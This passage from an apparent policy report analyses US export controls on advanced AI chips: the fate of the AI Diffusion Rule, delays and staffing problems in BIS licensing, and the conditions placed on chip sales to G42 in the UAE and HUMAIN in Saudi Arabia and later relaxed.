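The country cap, however, stayed fixed for three years. Its 50,000 H100s equalled about a third of one per cent of the world's AI compute in January 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and that share would have kept shrinking. CSIS calculated that the same allowance would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. A country that wanted more would have had to offer assurances or attract approved companies, and the cap was presumably meant to encourage this.

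### Eighteen months without enforcement

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office. BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply so that they could study the rule and comment on it. On 13 May, BIS, now under the new administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

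An agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. The Commerce Department had announced that it planned to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it, but GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a legal decision from May 2026, that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that the announcement was only the first step in a longer process. GAO accepted this argument about the planned repeal but not about the order to enforcement staff, which was already final.

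Exporters therefore had to decide how far to rely on the government's promise not to apply the law. The law firm Pillsbury said they were left to make "risk-based decisions".

BIS wrote a replacement. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the White House's regulatory office received a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026. BIS had earlier described its aim as "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. BIS later withdrew the draft, and by July its head was telling Congress that there would be no replacement.

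On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule as part of its rule on rented compute, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS noted that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

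### Did Chinese subsidiaries slip through?

BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left exporters asking whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement from one section of the regulations to another. The requirement was therefore now part of a rule that BIS was not enforcing.

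Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026. It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed a licence.

BIS maintains that no gap ever existed, because the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig support this reading in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, arguing that the pause covered only the AI Diffusion Rule's new obligations and that the older requirement "remains fully in force". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) agrees that the requirement survived but describes the guidance as closing "an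 ambiguity" that the rollback had created.

Tech Times, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials disagreed among themselves over whether the government had accidentally left the route open, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Senator Warren's letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites a press report that China may have obtained thousands of chips through an oversight, but nobody has published a confirmed count.

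BIS has the better legal argument. If the AI Diffusion Rule remained law until November 2026, as GAO found, the licence requirement it had moved also remained law. But an exporter reading the May 2025 announcement could reasonably have thought that BIS would not enforce it. Any such gap in practice lasted at most twelve and a half months, from the announcement to the guidance. Tech Times's figure of nearly eighteen months does not fit those dates.

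### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

The subsidiary requirement concerns advanced chips, but BIS also tried to close a broader loophole. The Entity List names particular companies, so a listed firm may be able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

On 10 November, less than six weeks after publishing the rule, BIS suspended it for a year. The Chinese business outlet Caixin linked the suspension to trade talks between the United States and China. As the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the two countries' trade truce.

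Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing made a matching move, extending its own suspension for two months from 10 November as part of an agreement reached in the two governments' eighth round of talks. The affiliates rule had become something to trade in negotiations, and a larger staff at BIS would not have kept it in force, because BIS had already written and published it.

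### How much hardware arrives during a delay

The same delay matters more when the stock of chips is growing quickly. Suppose that installed compute doubles every *d* months and that a rule arrives *L* months late. Over the delay, the stock grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The chips that were there at the start then make up 2^(−*L*/*d*) of the total, so the share installed during the delay is:

1 − 2^(−*L*/*d*)

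The November 2026 rule comes eighteen months after the date when companies should have begun complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. If compute doubles every twelve months, about 65 per cent of the compute in existence at the end of an eighteen-month period was added during it (1 − 2^(−1.5)). Emberson estimates that the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, which would raise that share to about 83 per cent.

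Much of the exposure builds up early. With a seven-month doubling time, the share is already 45 per cent after a six-month delay and reaches 70 per cent after twelve months. Cutting a six-month delay to three months lowers the share from 45 to 26 per cent, while cutting an eighteen-month delay to fifteen lowers it only from 83 to 77 per cent.

The formula measures exposure rather than harm, because it counts every chip that arrived before the rule, including those doing harmless work and those in the United States, which need no export licence. The stock in any one foreign country may grow faster or slower than the world's. A late rule can sometimes apply to hardware that is already running. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave foreign data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence.

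### Slow procedure or changes of policy?

Before 2025, much of the delay came from slow rulemaking. BIS took a year to revise its first chip limits and more than two years to control high-bandwidth memory. Studying the technology took some of that time, and diplomacy took some. Rhodium Group describes long efforts to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their own controls on chip-making equipment.

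After May 2025, policy changes explain more of the delay. The draft reached the White House on 26 February 2026, about halfway through the eighteen months without a working replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS and other agencies may have needed all of the first nine and a half months to write it, because they were short of staff. Warren's letter says the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its employees. But for the remaining nine months the government had a draft and chose not to issue it. Slow drafting therefore explains at most about half of the delay, and probably less, because BIS could have repealed the old rule without waiting for a new one.

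Once officials had decided to act, the legal steps took only days. BIS answered the memo about subsidiaries in two days, and the November 2026 rule was in force three days after filing. The timing of that rule also suggests that politics played a part. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) also discusses the rule in the context of the scandal.

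The United States clearly suspended the affiliates rule because of trade talks with China, and the suspension will have lasted at least fourteen months by January 2027. There is much less evidence that the talks delayed a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration called that rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and the law firm Morrison Foerster mentions protests against it from industry and American allies and partners.

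Warren wrote in her letter that BIS had published only four notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, by late July 2026, the fewest in 24 years. Either a staff shortage or a deliberate freeze could explain the low number.

The confusion over Chinese subsidiaries also arose because BIS changed its policy through a press release without amending the regulations. A short formal repeal in May 2025 could have restored the 2023 requirement to its previous place in the regulations, and exporters would have had no reason to ask whether it still applied.

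## How export licences are reviewed and where they are held up

Since November 2026, a company selling American AI chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre has had to apply for a licence. Its application goes to the licensing branch of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which lost nearly a fifth of its staff between early 2025 and April 2026.

### One application, step by step

If the seller files on 1 December 2026, BIS has nine calendar days, until 10 December, for a first review. It can then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which includes those three departments and Commerce, and then if necessary to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which works at assistant-secretary level. BIS must decide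 the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, by 1 March 2027. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that the clock stops only in a few circumstances, such as while the applicant answers a request for more information.

Few licence applications reach the committees. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS processed 37,943 applications that year. It approved 85 per cent, returned 13 per cent and denied 2 per cent. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 of those went on to the higher committee.

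Some disputes happen only because officials can't get the information they need. BIS handles applications on an unclassified system but sends them to the other departments through a classified one. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which few people outside BIS can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they don't always know such a report exists. Officials have sometimes recommended denying a licence just to start a dispute, because the dispute process gives every department more information.

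Approved licences often carry conditions, such as limits on sending technology on to China. Defense Department officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and said the conditions repeated the exporter's assurances or did not apply to the deal. BIS may have been right each time, but it had not consulted the other departments. Defense officials noticed the removals only when they looked up old licences as precedents for new ones.

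Some evidence suggests that licensing officers decided cases correctly. The Commerce Department's inspector general checked 76 of the 17,801 licences for China approved in fiscal years 2018–2022 and found none that broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. But even if the inspectors chose them at random, a sample this small can't rule out errors in up to about 4 per cent of the licences, or roughly 700.

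### What the processing times measure

Published figures for the average wait range from 38 days to more than 180, partly because they cover different applications.

| Period | Applications | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | All | About 40 days |
| Fiscal 2022 | Involving China | About 77 days |
| Fiscal 2023 | All (37,943) | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | All | 60 days |
| First half of 2025 | Chip companies' exports to allies | 76 days |
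| Calendar 2025 | All (about 30,500) | 62 days |
| Early 2026 | From technology exporters in a CSIS survey | Over 180 days at 56 per cent of firms |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average review time of 60 days for 2024, up from 38 days in 2023 and close to the 62 days of 2025. On that figure, nearly all of the increase came before President Trump returned to office and before the staff losses. Critics usually compare only 2023 with 2025, as Senator Warren does in her letter, and blame the current administration.

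The 2024 average is hard to check. BIS must report to Congress on each fiscal year, including its processing times, by 31 December under the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress* provision. Warren was still asking for the 2024 report in July 2026, according to her letter on the Senate Banking Committee website. The 2025 report mentions an indictment from March 2026, so it was also late.

An average over all applications is also a poor guide to chips, because about half of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for military items, firearms or spacecraft. The 76-day figure is more relevant, since the Semiconductor Industry Association collected it from its members for exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg, in a story reprinted by TTNews, that chips going to allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or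 the buyer is on a blacklist. These may therefore have been unusually difficult cases. Even so, they took about as long as applications involving China in fiscal 2022, which averaged about 77 days, according to the Reuters journalist Shepardson.

The official average also leaves out every application that is still waiting. TTNews, citing anonymous sources, reports that BIS processed roughly 25 per cent fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024, while applications fell by 15 per cent. If those figures are right and BIS kept up with new applications in 2024, it received about 4,000 more applications in 2025 than it decided. The longest waits would be among these undecided applications.

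CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and received 31 usable responses, about two-thirds from the semiconductor industry and nearly all from large firms. Only 22 per cent of respondents reported an average wait within the 90-day limit, and a third reported more than 240 days. Among those who gave a figure, 76 per cent had more than $10 million of exports on hold. One put its delayed exports at $6.5 billion, which CSIS treats as an extreme outlier.

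CSIS acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Industry associations distributed it, firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer, and nobody could verify the answers. CSIS also could not separate licences for China from licences for allies. Firms that named China as a main export market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, but the second group had only seven firms.

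*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) describes similar complaints from a July US-China Business Council survey, which also had 31 respondents. Two-thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years. The council's members want to sell to China, so they have an interest in the result, and some firms may have answered both surveys. The two surveys are good evidence that some chip exporters wait far longer than the official average, but we can't tell from them how many do.

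### Too few staff or closer control?

The licensing branch was stretched well before 2025. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2023, the number of applications BIS processed rose by 53 per cent, while the branch stayed at about 218 posts, according to GAO. Applications per post rose from about 114 to about 174.

In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that its budget for core export control work had been flat since 2010 after inflation (Nextgov, *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload*, 2024). GAO calculates that the agency's whole budget grew by 52 per cent in real terms between fiscal 2013 and 2024. Both figures can be right because much of the new money went to other work. Of the 182 posts BIS gained in that period, 104 were in a new office that looks for foreign threats in American communications and technology supply chains, and 76 were in enforcement.

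BIS has lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent, since 2024, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. If BIS replaced nobody, about 175 people remained in the licensing branch. The 30,500 applications of 2025 come to about 174 for each of them, the same as in 2023, so output seems to have fallen roughly in line with staff. The comparison is rough because people left gradually, so the average number at work during 2025 was higher than 175.

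The administration's defenders have other explanations for the fall in licences processed. One is that applications dropped by 15 per cent, which would account for more than half of it. However, the delays may have caused some of the drop in applications. Several firms told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some business because licensing had become too unpredictable.

The government also shut down for 43 days in the last quarter of 2025. The shutdown could have delayed only the decisions BIS made in the remaining weeks of the year, which would be about 15 per cent of the year's total if BIS otherwise worked at an even pace. If each of those decisions took 43 days longer, the average time for the year would rise by about six and a half days. This is more than the increase between 2024 and 2025, but much less than the increase since 2023.

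Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the current head of BIS, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors rarely did. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, so spending five minutes on each would take him over eight hours. Soon after the administration took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in effect in March 2025. The person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that tighter control had not caused a backlog.

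Some of the long waits are deliberate. BIS reports with pride that it granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, whereas the Biden administration had granted more than 2,100. Several firms in the CSIS survey said their applications for China were waiting at the final stage for policy guidance from the agency's leaders. Hiring more licensing officers would not clear those applications. CSIS nevertheless concludes that the problems "appear primarily administrative in nature", which fits the delays in routine cases better than those in cases involving China.

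Communication has suffered as well. Only 8 per cent of CSIS's respondents called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "very responsive". BIS says it answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. Both figures may be accurate, since exporters with overdue applications have more reason to call.

Nobody knows how many licensing officers BIS needs. It last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of that plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS reassessed its workload in March 2024 but did not show GAO the model behind the numbers. In June 2025 GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, better access to information for the other departments, consultation before BIS changes licence conditions, and clearer written guidance on those conditions. The Commerce Department agreed with all four recommendations, but all four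 remain open. In December 2025 the department told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and in May 2026 it had no progress to report on the workforce plan.

### How a backlog builds pressure for exemptions

Smugglers don't apply for licences, so delays fall on companies that follow the rules. More than half of the firms in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of delays. Respondents who knew about licensing abroad said that most allied governments decide within 60 days. Even exporters who accept the need for controls therefore have a reason to lobby for fewer.

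A government under this pressure can hire more officers, but they take time to learn the work. Requiring fewer licences is cheaper and shortens the queue at once. If officials exempt a whole country, nobody reviews exports to it, including the few that a careful officer would have refused. Understaffing can therefore delay safe exports at first and later give the government a reason to stop reviewing risky ones. The UAE's exemption in July 2026 removed one important buyer's orders from review, although it followed a diplomatic agreement and may have been unrelated to the backlog.

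An exemption can still make sense, because an officer who is approving a routine shipment to Canada has less time to review a new buyer in Malaysia, and BIS denies very few applications anyway. But exempting by country is crude, because the same country can have both reliable and unreliable buyers.

The November 2026 rule increases BIS's workload. Its 90-day grace period for foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies ends on 17 February 2027. After that, Morrison Foerster notes, those without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS has 90 days to decide each application, so it could lawfully take until the last day of the grace period to answer an operator that applied on the first. If BIS takes as long as the exporters in the CSIS survey reported, many operators will miss the deadline through no fault of their own. BIS would then have to restrict them anyway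 or delay the restrictions.

### Deadlines, staff and software

U.S. Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8289) in April 2026. Meeks said it would require BIS to review applications within 90 days, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*. But the bill says only that the commerce secretary "should" decide within 90 days, whereas the executive order behind the existing limit uses "shall". If there were still no decision after 120 days, the secretary would have to tell the applicant why.

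The bill also sets no consequence for missing the deadline, and it is hard to think of a good one. Automatic approval would let chips be exported before the review was finished, while automatic denial would punish exporters for the government's delay.

The bill's reporting requirements would probably do more good. Every quarter, BIS would have to give Congress the average and median processing times by country and type of item, and the number of applications that had waited 90 days or more. These figures would settle much of the argument over whether licences for chips going to allies are being held up. BIS's record with its annual reports suggests that the figures might be late.

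The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April. In June, Meeks proposed adding it to a larger bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The committee has also passed a separate bill to speed up licence reviews, according to *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (Global Sanctions, 2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) voted 39–5 to modernise BIS's computer systems, which could fix some of the problems that GAO found. New software can slow an office down at first, however. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* reports that moving to a new licensing platform brought "short-term operational challenges" in a year when the British office missed its own targets. On the day of the modernisation vote, the House committee also voted 44–0 for a bill that would add a "competitive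 market review" to some applications, giving BIS more work on each one.

BIS's budget rose by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, but most of the increase is for hundreds of new enforcement posts. CSIS recommends hiring more licensing officers, especially people who understand semiconductors, and letting career staff decide routine cases. Letting career staff decide would require no new money or law, but Kessler would have to give up some of his control.

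### Approving trusted buyers in advance

The Validated End-User (VEU) programme can reduce the number of licence applications without exempting whole countries. Officials vet a foreign company once, and American exporters can then ship it approved items without a separate licence for each order. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decides which companies qualify.

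Few companies have used it. The programme began in 2007 and for years covered only China and India. At the end of fiscal 2023 it had twelve approved companies, eleven of them in China. That year they received 411 shipments worth about $7.7 million, less than a thousandth of the $8.5 billion that American companies exported under licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Shipments since 2007 totalled $686 million, according to BIS.

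Data centres have been eligible for Validated End-User authorisation since October 2024, but must meet strict physical and cybersecurity standards at the start, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* shows that the application requirements were still in force in June 2026. BIS's list of achievements for 2025 includes the technology agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but no approved data centre.

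In September 2025 BIS revoked approvals that had let exporters ship chip-making equipment to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China without individual licences. The exporters then had to apply for licences again, which added to the licensing branch's work.

For data centres, advance approval gives officials more control than a country exemption does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* limits approval to specific sites, and a company may move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites. However, exporters can keep sending eligible chips to an approved site without a new licence, so officials would have to keep inspecting it to prevent the drift that Chavez describes.

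## The Gulf agreements: conditions on the chips and their removal

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved AI chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or the equivalent if it met American requirements on security and reporting. In July 2026 the department stopped requiring licences for G42's purchases, but HUMAIN still needs them. The Gulf is the fullest test of the critics' argument because US officials put conditions on large shipments there and later dropped some of them.

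### Who owns, runs and checks the sites

The table shows how four Gulf deals stood in October 2025, when Chavez compared them. Stargate UAE is a planned campus of ten square miles, with a first phase of one gigawatt. Amazon and HUMAIN are investing over $5 billion in a Saudi "AI Zone". Nvidia is supplying a separate HUMAIN cluster of 500 megawatts, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips.

| Deal | Who owns the site | Who runs it | Who checks it | What happens on a breach |
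|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (2024) | G42 | Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's data centres | A joint committee of the two companies; BIS through export licences | Financial penalties and arbitration in London |
| Stargate UAE (2025) | G42 | G42 runs the buildings; OpenAI, Oracle and others expect to run the AI systems | Unsettled; licences likely to include US inspection rights | No published terms |
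| Amazon–HUMAIN (2025) | Undisclosed | Amazon runs the cloud; HUMAIN builds and runs its own models | The companies' compliance staff; BIS through licences | No published terms beyond export law |
| Nvidia–HUMAIN (2025) | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | BIS through licences, likely with US inspection rights | No published terms beyond export law |

Only the Microsoft deal has known penalties. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board, and the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, this is a contract between the companies, though both governments had a say in the negotiations. G42 promised to obey American export law, guard against diversion and screen out Chinese customers. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can seek a remedy outside the Emirati courts.

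The contract gives Microsoft a remedy that export law does not, but Microsoft has to choose to use it. Microsoft owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so a claim against G42 would hurt its own business. The contract also appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs, which leaves out much of what G42 does. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies, but Chavez says it did so voluntarily. The companies have never released the contract, so outsiders can't check how large the penalties are or what would trigger them.

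Chavez recommends agreements of this kind as one layer of a wider system. He used to lead Microsoft's US public policy work and now advises companies on technology policy, which may influence his view of the Microsoft agreement.

### Fourteen months from announcement to first batch

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, and a preliminary agreement with the UAE followed. It reportedly allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, into the UAE each year. G42 would get 100,000, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel from the sites and to require activity logs, audits and American inspections.

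The chips were slow to follow. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that both countries still needed licences under Biden-era rules, and that concerns across the US bureaucracy slowed approvals. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges first. In October 2025, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) noted reports that the first approvals excluded G42. A G42 spokesperson said the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips.

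The approval came a month later. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, it depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance. The quantity was modest compared with the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had wanted and the 600,000 over three years that HUMAIN had talked of. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of Stargate UAE's first phase.

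Soliman supports the deals but urged the department to publish the security requirements so that other buyers would know what to build. Most of the public information comes from G42. Its press release, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, said that a "Regulated Technology Environment" approved under BIS guidelines would govern the chips. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department described the framework as "already operational" and promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

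The two accounts do not fully match. G42 said in November 2025 that the licences built on a "common operating picture" already developed with the United States. In April 2026 the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" one. The two may have meant different things by the phrase, but their statements do not make clear how much American officials could see of what the chips were doing.

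Licensing held back deployment during the fourteen months to July 2026. By then, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, and Just Security gives no number for it. HUMAIN had received at least some of its chips in December 2025.

### What the July rule removed and what it kept

The UAE's move into Country Group A:5 on 10 July 2026 did not by itself remove the licence requirement for AI chips, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts the buyers on a new list.

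The list covers three groups of buyers. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can buy without a licence indefinitely, but state-owned companies and government contractors can't. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can also buy without a licence indefinitely: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its affiliate Core42 can buy without one until 6 April 2027.

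The next table shows what this means for G42, including the effect of the November 2026 rule on remote access.

| Condition | G42's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A licence for buying chips for use in the UAE | G42 needs none until 6 April 2027 |
| The limit of 35,000 chips | The new exemption has no limit on quantity |
| Security and reporting conditions | These came with the licences, so new licence-free shipments arrive without them |
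| Entity List and other controls on particular users and uses | These still apply |
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | The licence conditions ended in July; a narrower worldwide rule has applied since 19 November |
| The contract with Microsoft | It is private, so the July rule does not cancel it |

Just Security wrote that G42 could now buy "millions of AI chips" without the earlier security conditions. This is legally correct while the exemption lasts, because the rule sets no maximum, but power, buildings and Nvidia's supply will limit what G42 can install in nine months. At the rate in the preliminary agreement, G42 would receive about 74,000 chips before April, roughly twice what the Commerce Department approved in November 2025.

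The rule is less clear about what happens in April. BIS explains that G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, but it does not define the term. Under the stricter binding text, the approval expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The Jerusalem Post, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42. American ownership would give US officials more power over the company, but the chips would still be in the UAE. Chavez warns that a host country's sovereignty over the physical site may in the end override American influence.

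Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary applications, have no stated role. BIS also intends to favour licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati AI investor that is not on the list.

BIS expects the rule to save only about 50 applications a year, a tiny fraction of its workload, so the rule was probably not meant to shorten the licensing queue. The exemption still removes a great deal of hardware from review, because a handful of those applications could cover more computing power than thousands of others.

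### How the November rule affects the UAE

Just Security also complained that the July rule had removed the licence conditions limiting Chinese companies' rental of chips in the UAE. BIS restored part of those limits in November with a new rule on rented compute, which Morrison Foerster explains applies worldwide. BIS placed the new rule among the controls that the July exemptions expressly do not override, so it binds G42 and the American companies on the list.

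The rule applies only where a data centre supplies Chinese or other covered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, using CSIS's conversions. This threshold is far below the 35,000 chips that G42 won approval for in 2025, but it is looser than G42's promise to Microsoft to exclude Chinese customers altogether. For the listed companies, the gap between the July and November rules lasted just over four months.

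The November rule did not restore the other conditions. To buy more chips, G42 does not have to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on how it uses them or admit American inspectors. The rule imposed new licence requirements on five countries, but not on the UAE. However, BIS warned that it could downgrade the export status of any country that tolerates evasion of the rule, so the UAE could lose its place in Country Group A:5.

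In July, BIS kept the licence requirement for exporting the most powerful chips to the UAE by continuing to enforce part of the AI Diffusion Rule there, and in November it repealed most of that rule. BIS plainly meant in July to keep requiring licences for sales to unlisted Emirati buyers, but an exporter selling to one should check which provision now requires the licence.

### Drift at a growing site

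Chavez expects "scale-driven drift" at sites on this scale, where a licensed site grows in small steps that trigger no new review. This can happen because a licence covers a shipment, while the risk depends on the whole site.

If the operator of the 100,000-chip site in his example added 5 per cent more chips each time, the site would more than double after fifteen expansions, to about 208,000 chips. A rule requiring a new review for any single expansion above 10 per cent would never apply. A rule requiring one once the site had grown by 25 per cent since its last review would apply at the fifth expansion.

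Counting chips would still miss growth in computing power that comes from upgrades. By CSIS's conversions, one GB300 does about as much arithmetic as 3.8 H100s, so replacing 100,000 H100s with the same number of GB300s would nearly quadruple an operator's computing power. Chavez suggests judging scale by power capacity, compute density and operational complexity, which together would reflect such an upgrade.

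A site's power supply can also show how much room it has to grow. Chavez expected Stargate UAE's first gigawatt to support around 100,000 GB300s, but on Soliman's estimate that many chips need only a fifth of a gigawatt. One of the estimates may be wrong. If both are right, the site could take another 400,000 chips without more power, and it would look almost the same from outside.

So far, the UAE is a poor example of drift because BIS removed the limits there openly and all at once, so the listed companies no longer have a reviewed size to drift from. Saudi Arabia is a better example. HUMAIN hopes to grow from its first 18,000 Nvidia chips to hundreds of thousands over five years, and each new shipment will need a licence. Whether its sites drift will depend on whether licensing officers look at the running total or only at the latest order.

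### The administration's reasons and the critics' objections

The administration justified the July decision mainly by pointing to the UAE's value as a military and commercial partner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The rule itself adds that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has over $1 trillion invested in the United States. The bureau also says it has an export control officer in the UAE and works with authorities there to prevent diversion.

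Few of these reasons for rewarding the UAE concern the security of a data centre. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *The Wall Street Journal* that help in the war does not show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure. The rule's explanation mentions no inspection of the chips G42 had already received. If BIS had checked them and found everything in order, that would have been a much better argument for lifting the conditions than the UAE's military support.

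Just Security also argues that Washington got little in return. BIS points to the UAE's promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. But that promise was already part of the May 2025 framework, and BIS says the UAE "reaffirmed" it. The plan for G42 to become an American company may be the more valuable concession, if it happens.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the decision to raise the country's export status formal recognition of the UAE as one of America's most trusted technology partners. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the criticism as inaccurate. The claim that the decision will strengthen security is partly convincing, because American cloud companies now have an easier route to the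 UAE, and Chavez thinks trouble is easier to spot at sites that American firms run themselves. The claim is weaker for the chips that G42 runs itself.

The most serious allegation is of a conflict of interest. Just Security reports that the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Tahnoon also controls G42, and he bought the stake before the November 2025 approvals. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

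The investment and its timing have been reported, but the claim that it influenced the chip decisions is an inference. Just Security says only that the tie "may also have helped". The order of events is consistent with that suspicion and with the administration's account, since the UAE's help in the war also came before the July rule. G42's first approval was slow and covered about a third of the chips it had wanted for one year, which would be surprising if the investment had simply bought access.

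Even if the investment had no influence, it makes the secrecy around the security requirements harder to defend. The public has to trust that officials judged G42's safeguards on their merits, even though the president's family has a financial tie to the man who controls the company.

### Outside auditors

An independent auditor could reduce the need for that trust. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal proposes giving outside security consultants a permanent role at large foreign sites. Its *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues that the United States' main problem is not knowing who uses American chips and for what purpose, and that more restrictions are not necessarily the answer. It recommends that operators build monitoring into a site from the start, to produce continuous evidence of compliance. Routine sales in trusted markets would need only light checks.

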